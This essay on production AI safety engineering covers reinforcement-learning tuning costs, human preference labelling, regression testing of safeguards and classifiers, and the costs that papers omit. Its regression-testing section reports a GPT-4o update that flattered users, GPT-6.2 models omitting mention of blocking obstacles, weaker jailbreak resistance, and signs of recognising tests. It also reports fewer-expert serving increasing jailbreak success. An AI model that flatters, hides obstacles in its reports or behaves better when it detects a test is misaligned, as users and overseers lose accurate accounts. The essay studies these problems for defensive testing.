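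Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four additions, with five seeds and several learning rates, which was practical because their agents were so small. With four learning rates, that design would take 320 runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, it would use 5.1 million GPU-hours, almost 13 times as much as the whole study by Khatri and colleagues.

Changing one setting at a time reduces the 81 runs to nine, but it misses interactions such as the one between numerical precision and the type of loss. A team could instead eliminate candidates in stages: try 20 recipes for 4,000 GPU-hours each, rerun the best four for 16,000 each, and run the winner for the full 100,000. This takes 244,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2 million for 20 full runs. But the first stage would probably eliminate the larger batch, which has made only 15% of its gain by then. Fitting curves is of limited help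 because Khatri and colleagues discard the first 1,500 GPU-hours as unrepresentative. At their rate of testing, a 4,000-hour run leaves about 17 points for estimating the ceiling, the midpoint and the slope.

Many teams will therefore need a method that still works when a setting is badly chosen. In the same study, changing the upper limit on probability changes in DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, changed the highest performance that training could reach. CISPO, which caps the importance ratio, performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. A team that can afford only one full run may benefit more from this tolerance than from a slightly higher best score.

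## Collecting human preference data at production scale

A model trained on poor preference data will learn the wrong behaviour, even if the training run is stable. Researchers can often download a public set of comparisons, but a company needs people to compare its own model's answers under its own rules. It has to collect new comparisons as the model and the rules change.

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI chose and instructed its annotators. *Llama 2* (2023) gives a similar account for Meta's open-weight chat models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia released for anyone to use.

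| | InstructGPT | Llama 2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors | Annotators who passed four tests | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
| Prompts | Mostly from customers | Written by the annotators | From public chat logs |
| Task | Rank 4 to 9 responses | Choose between 2 responses | Choose between 2 responses |
| Size | About 33,000 prompts | 1.4 million comparisons | About 40,000 comparisons, with 3 to 5 labels each |

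### Writing the guidelines

Annotators need a definition of "better". OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A detailed answer to a dangerous request could therefore be preferred in training but marked down in evaluation. OpenAI also replaced a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" with questions about specific content, such as violence, because the original question made annotators guess how someone might use the answer.

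The wording of the guidelines affects the trained model. Nvidia asked its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would score about 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention to style partly explains the low score.

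Safety data usually needs its own guidelines and collection process. Nvidia's annotators skipped every request for unsafe content, whatever the user's apparent intent, so the dataset is of little use for teaching a model when to refuse. Meta collected safety data separately, using adversarial prompts written by annotators. Both responses were safe in 47% of the resulting comparisons, and both were unsafe in 35%. Only 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one, so at that rate a team that wanted 10,000 such pairs would need about 56,000 comparisons.

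### Choosing and training annotators

OpenAI tested how often candidate annotators agreed with its researchers about sensitive text and how to rank responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Meta's first test for annotators took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading and writing. A later test required them to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

Tests like these select annotators who already share the company's judgement. That is reasonable for a safety policy, which the company is entitled to set, but it makes agreement among the annotators weak evidence that the public would agree with them.

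Training annotators is easier to justify when they stay on a project. InstructGPT's annotators each ranked responses to more than 800 prompts on average, while Nvidia's much larger workforce supplied only about 20 to 30 labels per person. Nvidia needed a broad workforce because it wanted science graduates, working programmers and fluent speakers of 13 languages.

### Prompts and responses

OpenAI began by asking annotators to write prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to its earlier models. Once real requests were available, it removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each customer and filtered out personal information. Real prompts resemble the traffic the model will face, but they require extra privacy work.

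Meta took the two responses in each pair from different versions of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling, to make the pairs more diverse. Choosing pairs at random wastes labels on comparisons with obvious outcomes. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested alternatives in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. When the labelling budget was small, the best method was based on a Swiss tournament, in which competitors with similar records play each other.

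Pairs of responses that are close in quality produce the least reliable labels. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' choice on 94.3% of safety pairs where they had rated one response significantly better, but on only 55.3% of near-ties. Meta considered accuracy on the clear cases more important.

Ranking several responses at once saves reading time. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. But those pairs overlap heavily, which makes them less useful for training than 36 pairs from different prompts. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so the team had to treat all the pairs from each prompt as a single training example.

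The same caution applies to a newer way of getting more training pairs from each comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds if they also marked specific passages. A language model then created an extra training pair for each passage the annotator disliked, which raised the average from 1 pair to 10.4.

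### How much annotators disagree

OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening raised agreement.

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability *a*. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

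*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each label is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three annotators would be right about 93% of the time, so tripling the labelling bill would cut the error rate from about 16% to 7%. A majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. Real gains are probably smaller, because some comparisons have no right answer and annotators with similar tastes make similar mistakes.

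Nvidia reports much higher agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.890 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but measured it after filtering. Annotators scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Nvidia kept the three scores closest together and discarded the item if those differed by more than two points. If five people gave scores of −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2, Nvidia would keep the first three, and the released item would look almost unanimous even though two of the five had preferred the other response.

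High agreement also can't reveal a bias that the annotators share. Nvidia trained one reward model on its English comparisons and another on its multilingual ones, then tested whether each preferred a correct answer to a flawed one. Both models chose correctly about 85% of the time when both answers were short. When the flawed answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. Yet the multilingual annotators had the lowest agreement in the dataset, with a kappa of 0.857. The cause is unclear because they worked for a different vendor and on different prompts, but a team choosing between the two sets by agreement would have picked the one that taught a stronger bias towards longer answers.

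More data did not fix the problem. A reward model trained on all 40,476 comparisons scored 78.5% on this test, only slightly more than the 77.3% scored by one trained on Nvidia's previous dataset of 9,125. A model trained on only the 8,063 multilingual comparisons scored 82.4%.

Outsiders can rarely make such checks. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on human feedback, which found that most gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

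### What a comparison costs

Hourly pay varies widely with expertise. Business Insider reports that Mercor, which recruits people to produce AI training data, offered some contractors $16 an hour for general work. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said Mercor pays $95 an hour on average, while rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI pay about $30. Foody has an interest in understating rivals' pay, so the $30 figure is only a rough guide. At the top of the range, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys.

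The buyer pays more than the worker receives. According to the research firm Sacra, payments to contractors make up 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At 65%, the buyer pays about $46 for every $30 the worker receives.

The total cost of a collection is roughly

*n* × *r* × (*t* × *w* + *q*) / (1 − *d*)

where *n* is the number of usable items, *r* the labels per item, *t* the time per label, *w* the buyer's hourly cost, *q* the cost of checking each label and *d* the share of items that the team discards.

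For a dataset the size of Nvidia's, *n* is 40,476 and *r* is about 4. With *t* at 419 seconds and *w* at $46, each label costs $5.37. Few published figures exist for checking and discards, so this example assumes that reviewers repeat one label in ten, which adds $0.54 per label, and that the team discards 10% of items.

| Worker's hourly pay | Cost per label, with checking | Cost per usable item | Total |
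|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $3.15 | $14 | $0.57 million |
| $30 | $5.91 | $26 | $1.06 million |
| $95 | $18.71 | $83 | $3.37 million |
| $400 | $78.79 | $350 | $14.2 million |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of one human preference in 2026 at about $1 to over $10, and the $30 row fits that range. Nvidia's annotators also rated each response on five scales and explained their ratings, which takes longer, so the row isn't an estimate of Nvidia's actual bill. At the same $30 rate and one label per item, the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $9.3 million.

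The formula leaves out annotator training, and one paid hour of it for each of 6,400 annotators would add about $295,000 at the $30 rate, more than a quarter of the total. A team that needs a smaller budget would save most by collecting fewer labels per item, since the cost is proportional to *r*. The discard rate matters less when it is low. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds 12.5% to the cost, but raising it from 10% to 50% adds 80%.

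### When low pay costs more

By the formula, cutting pay from $30 to $16 would save money unless the discard rate rose above 52%. The greater danger is errors that the filters don't catch.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI systems, describes the work of a pseudonymous writer, Katya. Katya joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people, where each task took hours. Nobody told Katya whose model the data was for or how the client would use it, and managers paused the project after two days, then cancelled it. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction session 45 minutes after signing, and Katya worked until too tired to stay awake. An exhausted annotator who doesn't know the purpose of a task will probably struggle to apply a subtle rule.

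Some contractors on Mercor's $16-an-hour project had previously earned as much as $60 an hour. One told Business Insider the work was "demoralizing". Neither report measured how the lower pay affected accuracy, but when experienced contractors leave, the project loses their training.

OpenAI worked more closely with its contractors, who numbered about 40, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The 19 who replied to an anonymous survey generally said they enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair. This contact is much harder to maintain with thousands of people.

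### Why labels age

Meta collected the Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, averaging about 100,000 comparisons a week. At 419 seconds per comparison, this work would occupy nearly 300 people full time. Meta worked in batches because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Before each new round of training, Meta had people compare answers from the latest versions of the model, because older comparisons can become less useful as the model changes. Suppose the early comparisons mostly set polite answers against rude ones. The reward model learns to score politeness, and the chat model learns to be polite. Both responses to a prompt are then polite, and the old comparisons give little guidance about which is more accurate.

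Old comparisons can still be useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. A likely reason is that DPO adjusts the probabilities of the exact responses in the data. If the current model would almost never write those responses, adjusting their probabilities does little to improve the ones it does write. A team that relies on DPO should expect to replace much of its data in every round.

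Newer comparisons can also be less informative. As Llama 2 improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as near-ties. Nvidia leaves ties out of reward-model training, and for a team that does the same, more ties raise *d*. If *d* rose from 10% to 40%, each usable comparison would cost 50% more.

Labels can become wrong when policies or facts change. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Claude Fable 5, it had to produce new training data for the classifier. Preference data would have the same problem, since a comparison that favored refusing a laboratory question would still train the model to refuse after the rules allowed an answer. Nvidia's annotators checked whether answers were outdated as of July 2024, so answers they accepted as current may be wrong now.

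A team can find the affected labels more easily if it has recorded which version of the guidelines applied and why the annotator made each choice. Nvidia required annotators to explain every preference in 10 to 50 words.

### Replacing annotators with a model

Developers can avoid these costs by having a language model compare the responses. This is far cheaper, and the price gap has grown. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI judge. The textbook's 2026 figure for an AI label is under $0.01, at least 100 times less than for a human one.

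The cost ratio between human and AI labels depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28. The paper reports a tenfold gap, which fits the total costs, but the difference per label is about 77-fold. The human labels were cheap because each took only about 19 seconds of paid time. Human preference labels cost much more, mainly because someone has to read two long answers carefully.

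The evidence on quality is more mixed. The statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. But mixing the two brought no visible benefit in the 2023 experiments. A model trained on human labels beat its starting point in 74% of comparisons, or 67% after correcting for length. With AI labels added, the figures were 71% and 61%.

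Nvidia also trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on two public datasets that combined human and AI labels. The resulting reward models scored 73.6% and 76.3% on the test of correct and flawed answers, compared with 78.5% for the model trained on Nvidia's full human-labelled dataset. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the labels may not explain the gap. The AI labels came from older models, and today's AI judges are probably much better.

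A stronger AI judge can still be biased, for example toward answers in its own style. The textbook calls human data "high-noise and low-bias". Collecting several labels per item reduces noise, but asking the same model five times doesn't remove its bias. However, the English annotators seemed to prefer long answers, which suggests that human data can be quite biased too. People are therefore a useful check on an AI judge mainly when their biases differ from the judge's.

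### Sending only some comparisons to people

Splitting the comparisons between people and a model could keep most of the saving. If a team sent 20% of the 40,476 comparisons to people at $26 each and the rest to a model at $0.01 each, the human labels would cost about $210,000 and the model labels about $320. The budget would then depend almost entirely on how many comparisons people label, and the quality of the data would depend on which ones they label.

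*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the most promising mixture. Miranda and colleagues tested HyPER on reward models and on choosing the best of several responses. They did not test whether the advantage holds after training with DPO or reinforcement learning, which is what a production team most needs to know. *Who Should We Listen to More?* itself trains with DPO on a mixture, using human labels for selected comparisons and AI probabilities for the rest.

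Hiring gives some indication of where laboratories still want people. Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors in 2025, while Mercor now has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. This is only indirect evidence that human labels are better, and much of the work isn't for safety. Still, laboratories with access to the strongest models would have little reason to pay lawyers $400 an hour for judgements those models could reliably supply.

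Many of these experts no longer compare answers. On Katya's first project, people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer good. A set of criteria takes hours to write, but an AI judge can then apply it to any number of responses. It should also stay useful longer than a comparison, because it describes the task and isn't tied to two answers from an old model. It would still need rewriting if the policy changed.

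## Regression testing when the model or the serving software changes

A safeguard's test results apply to one model, one policy and one version of the serving software, and companies keep changing all three. A regression test repeats an earlier test after such a change to check that what used to work still does.

Activation probes are especially easy to break by accident. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless exchanges follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above the average. The probe then flags 0.05% of those exchanges. If retraining the model raises every score by 0.2 standard deviations, the threshold is only 3.09 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags 0.10%. This shift doubles the false alarms but would be hard to see in a plot of the scores. Khatri warns that probes can get worse with new checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights),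 new prompt templates and new subjects.

A new policy changes the correct labels for some requests in the test set. When a company narrows its rules, as Anthropic did for biology, some requests that were labeled "block" should now be labeled "allow". The team has to relabel the set and rerun the old version of the safeguard on it, or it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the new safeguard or the new rules.

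Changes to the serving software are the easiest to overlook, because the weights stay the same.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

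OpenAI had tested the update offline on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experts had spent time talking to the model. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered use by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company launched the model on the basis of the offline and A/B test results.

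The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because it also relied on what users liked at the time.

The release took about a day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but with the same measurements OpenAI might at first have seen only more good ratings.

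OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative. This commitment is probably the most valuable change, because an expert can sense a problem before anyone has written a test for it.

### What the tests caught in GPT-6.2

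By November 2026 OpenAI was testing for many more kinds of behaviour. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

OpenAI could detect the change because it repeats its tests across releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an October update, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI released the models anyway, with added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. This was much quicker than retraining, but the tendency remains in the weights. Developers who use the models with their own prompts need their own fix, and OpenAI has to repeat the test whenever it edits the instructions.

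The new models had also become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries in response. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users, but the scores don't measure the size of that effect.

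Outside testers found another regression before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of requests on a biological misuse benchmark with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI sent updated variants on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused 100%.

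The variants with all production safeguards refused 100% of requests throughout, because their classifiers blocked the requests. A test of the complete product would therefore have missed the loss of the model's own refusals. Those refusals matter when an attack gets past the classifiers or a trusted customer has them switched off.

### Three bugs and no new weights

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude noticed that its answers had got worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its serving systems. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so Anthropic has to make it behave the same way on all three.

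| Bug | Began | What went wrong | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious errors | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 4 September |

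The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic balanced load across servers then raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. The routing was also "sticky", meaning later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

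An average over all traffic can hide a routing bug. If misrouted answers scored 10 points lower on a quality test, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall average by only 0.08 points. Separate results for each type of server would show the whole 10-point drop.

Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the bugs. The Decoder reports that the symptoms varied by platform and model, which made the causes hard to identify. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

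Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The continuous tests address the more general weakness, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have found the routing bug. Anthropic described a loss of quality and reported no effect on refusals, so the incident is only indirect evidence about safety.

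### Faster serving and weaker refusals

A common way to speed up mixture-of-experts models is to send each token to fewer experts than usual, which an operator can do in vLLM with a one-line setting. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing how this affects refusals.

Each model received 472 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. It answered once with all its usual experts and once with about two-thirds of them, always choosing the most likely token. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the results for one template and for plain requests.

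| Model | Experts kept | Harmful answers before, jailbreak | Change, jailbreak | Change, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 points | 0.0 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 | 0.0 |
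| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 | −4.9 |

The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. Scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, fell by at most 1.8 points. On Qwen1.5-MoE, results on plain requests showed no net change, and refusals of harmless questions fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which looks like an improvement. Human annotators confirmed the largest effect but found it somewhat smaller, at 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite they found an effect of 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

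Of the 101 answers from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. The researchers therefore run all the usual experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. This brought the three worst-affected models within 1.3 points of their original rates. On 889 new requests, the remaining increases were 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points. With a different jailbreak template, however, the method left Ling-lite 12.5 points worse than the original, while simply using fewer experts left it 6.8 points worse.

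Operators of a busy service have little reason to take this risk. Using fewer experts made generation 15% to 28% faster with eight requests in a batch. With 128 requests, four of the six models the researchers timed sped up by at most 5%, because a large batch uses almost every expert anyway.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, is a more common way to save memory and time. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested it in one case, a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE. This version lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but it gave harmful answers 8.5 points less often than the original. They cite earlier work in which quantising the weights made little difference to the safety of most models, and other work in which compressing the key-value cache removed refusals. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety, whether it falls or holds steady, and a team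 has to test refusals for each model and each optimisation. Their test of 1,416 requests took only minutes on one GPU.

### Why identical runs differ

An inference engine can give different answers to the same prompt even if it always picks the most likely token. GPU programs, called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the engine picks, which affects the rest of the answer.

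In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), He and colleagues at Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to one prompt in this way and got 80 different texts. They then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the team improved one of them. SGLang's developers later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version.

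When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the unchanged DeepSeek-V2-Lite twice with the prompts in a different order, 17 of the 472 answers went from safe to harmful and 19 went from harmful to safe, a net change of two. A regression test that failed whenever an old prompt got a newly harmful answer would fail constantly, even when the model hadn't changed. Over 84 such comparisons, the net change never exceeded 2.75 percentage points, so a two-point rise in harmful answers on a set of this size is weak evidence that the model has become less safe.

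A slowdown of 34% or more from batch-invariant settings is hard to justify for all traffic but easy to accept in a test. But the test then runs on different software from the product, so it could miss a bug in the production kernels. It seems best to use the production settings to decide whether to release, and the batch-invariant settings to find out which change caused a difference.

### How many exchanges a test needs

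Suppose a team wants to know whether a classifier's false-positive rate has risen from 0.05% to 0.10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. If it draws a separate sample of harmless exchanges for each version, the number it needs in each sample is about

*n* = (1.64 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.64 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The answer is about 37,000 exchanges per version, in which the team would expect about 19 false flags from the old version and 37 from the new. A test that also looked for a fall in the rate would need about 47,000.

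A set of 5,000 exchanges is far too small. To keep false alarms below 5%, the team would have to raise the alarm only at six or more flags, and it would then miss the doubling 62% of the time.

Some designs need much less data:

| Comparison | Harmless exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| A separate sample for each version | 37,000 per version |
| The old rate is known from long use | 20,000 |
| Both versions score the same exchanges, and the new one only adds flags | 13,000 |
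| Average scores, if every score shifts equally | 310 per version |

In the second row, the team expects 10 false flags and raises the alarm at 16. The third row is a best case, because the advantage shrinks if the new version also drops some of the old flags. The last row uses the probe from the start of this section, whose scores all rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing average scores gives an early warning with little effort, but it can miss a change that affects only a few subjects, such as advanced chemistry, and the new false flags may be in those subjects.

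Recall is easier to test because the changes that matter are larger. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 340 harmful exchanges per version.

### Dozens of tests per release

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test but too high for each test in a large suite. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran 21 main tests, covering seven models with three kinds of prompt. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

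They used the Holm correction to prevent this. It sorts the tests by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/21 (about 0.0024), the next below 0.05/20, and so on until one misses its limit. Stricter limits require more data, so detecting the rise from 0.05% to 0.10% at the 0.0024 limit would take about 81,000 exchanges per version instead of 37,000.

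A team can also repeat only the tests that fail, using new data. If nothing has really changed, 100 tests would produce five false alarms on average, and only one in 20 of those would fail again. But if each test has an 80% chance of catching a real regression, requiring two failures lowers that chance to 64%. The lower chance is reasonable to accept for a small rise in refusals of cooking questions, but an alarm about help with nerve agents deserves an investigation even if the second test passes.

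### Building the suite

The core of the suite is a fixed set of harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that resemble misuse. The team should run it on the complete system and on each layer separately, since SecureBio found the lost refusals only when the classifiers were off. The team should also save the raw scores, because they can shift before any decision changes. Some of the requests have to stay out of every training set, or the test results will improve even if the safeguard hasn't.

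**Engine equivalence.** A probe needs a further test because an engine update can change which activations it receives. Before each release of Undercurrent, Khatri's library for running probes in vLLM, a script builds two tiny models with random weights, one Llama-type and one GPT-2-type, and runs each in both Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM at 32-bit precision. The two engines' activations at the first and last layers must match to within a relative error of 0.001 for every token. Reading the wrong tensor would produce an error about a thousand times that limit, so the test would easily catch it.

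The same limit would probably be too strict for a production model in BF16, where rounding a single number can change it by 0.4%. A looser limit would still catch a wrong tensor. But the test can't show whether a probe still works on a new checkpoint, because both engines would be running that checkpoint and their results would match.

Every incident should lead to a test that can be replayed after later changes, such as Anthropic's check for stray characters. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests built from real tasks are also harder for a model to recognise as tests.

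Replay can also estimate violation rates before launch. OpenAI used conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, or 466 violations per million outputs. The estimate depends on people using the new model as they used the old one, but they may ask for more insults if the new model is better at writing them.

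The most useful way to test a new classifier is shadow deployment, in which the old version keeps making the decisions while both versions score the same live traffic. Reviewers then read only the exchanges on which the two disagree. If the old version flags 0.05% of exchanges and the new one flags 0.10%, they disagree on between 500 and 1,500 exchanges per million, which is a manageable number to review.

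**Gradual release.** In the hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, a new version given 1% of traffic handles 37,000 exchanges in under an hour. That is enough to detect a doubling of the flag rate, though an hour of traffic may not resemble a whole day's. The same 1% contains only about 10 harmful exchanges a day, so collecting 340 would take more than a month. The company therefore has to measure recall on stored attacks, however slowly it releases the model.

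OpenAI's rollback to the old GPT-4o took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A company that uses probes has to restore the old model's weights along with the probe, threshold and prompt that the team tested with that model. The engine also has to discard any cached text from the new model. Practising the whole procedure before launch would show how long it takes.

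## Costs that papers leave out

A team that adopts a method needs to budget for serving code, labelled data and repeated testing. When estimating these costs in advance, it usually has little information beyond the paper.

The table covers five papers on methods intended for production. "Reported" means the paper gives a figure for its own system. "Partly" means it gives a substitute, such as a figure from another setting or a description without numbers. "Absent" means the main text has neither. A purely relative figure, such as "40 times cheaper", doesn't count as absolute compute.

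| Paper | Absolute compute | Latency | False alarms on live traffic | Label cost | Failed runs and tuning | Staff time | Upkeep after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Constitutional Classifiers | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini probes | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
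| Alfano and colleagues, Iris | Reported | Reported | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Khatri, Undercurrent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Not applicable | Reported | Partly | Partly |

Only three of the 35 cells are marked "reported". Two are for Iris, and the third is for a small example probe that took about four minutes per run to train on a laptop. None of the papers gives a false-alarm rate that people checked on live traffic. Anthropic counted refusals and flags, while the Gemini and Iris teams used recorded conversations.

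Some of these marks are debatable, and five papers are not a representative sample. But these papers are about production, so a typical paper on a new safety method probably contains less information about costs. Papers on training sometimes report compute more fully. For example, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues gave the total for their reinforcement learning study (more than 400,000 GPU-hours) and the points at which their baselines broke down.

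### What a percentage hides

The 23.7% overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers is a ratio of prices. Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges, in which the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607, and applied its public API prices. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the basis for both classifiers, cost $0.80 per million input tokens. The classifiers read the prompt and the answer but write almost nothing, so the costs per exchange are roughly:

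- guarded model: 19,323 × $3/million + 607 × $15/million = $0.067
- classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80/million = $0.016

The ratio is 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure. The calculation also assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is complete, but in production the classifier has to read the answer as it streams.

The percentage depends heavily on the length of prompts and answers. With a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the same classifiers would add only about 9%, because writing the answer would account for most of the guarded model's cost. A company whose users ask short questions would overestimate its bill if it relied on the headline percentage.

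The absolute cost is still large. At $0.016 per exchange, the hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day would cost about $1.6 million a day. Anthropic's own cost would be lower, because this estimate uses list prices, which include its profit margin.

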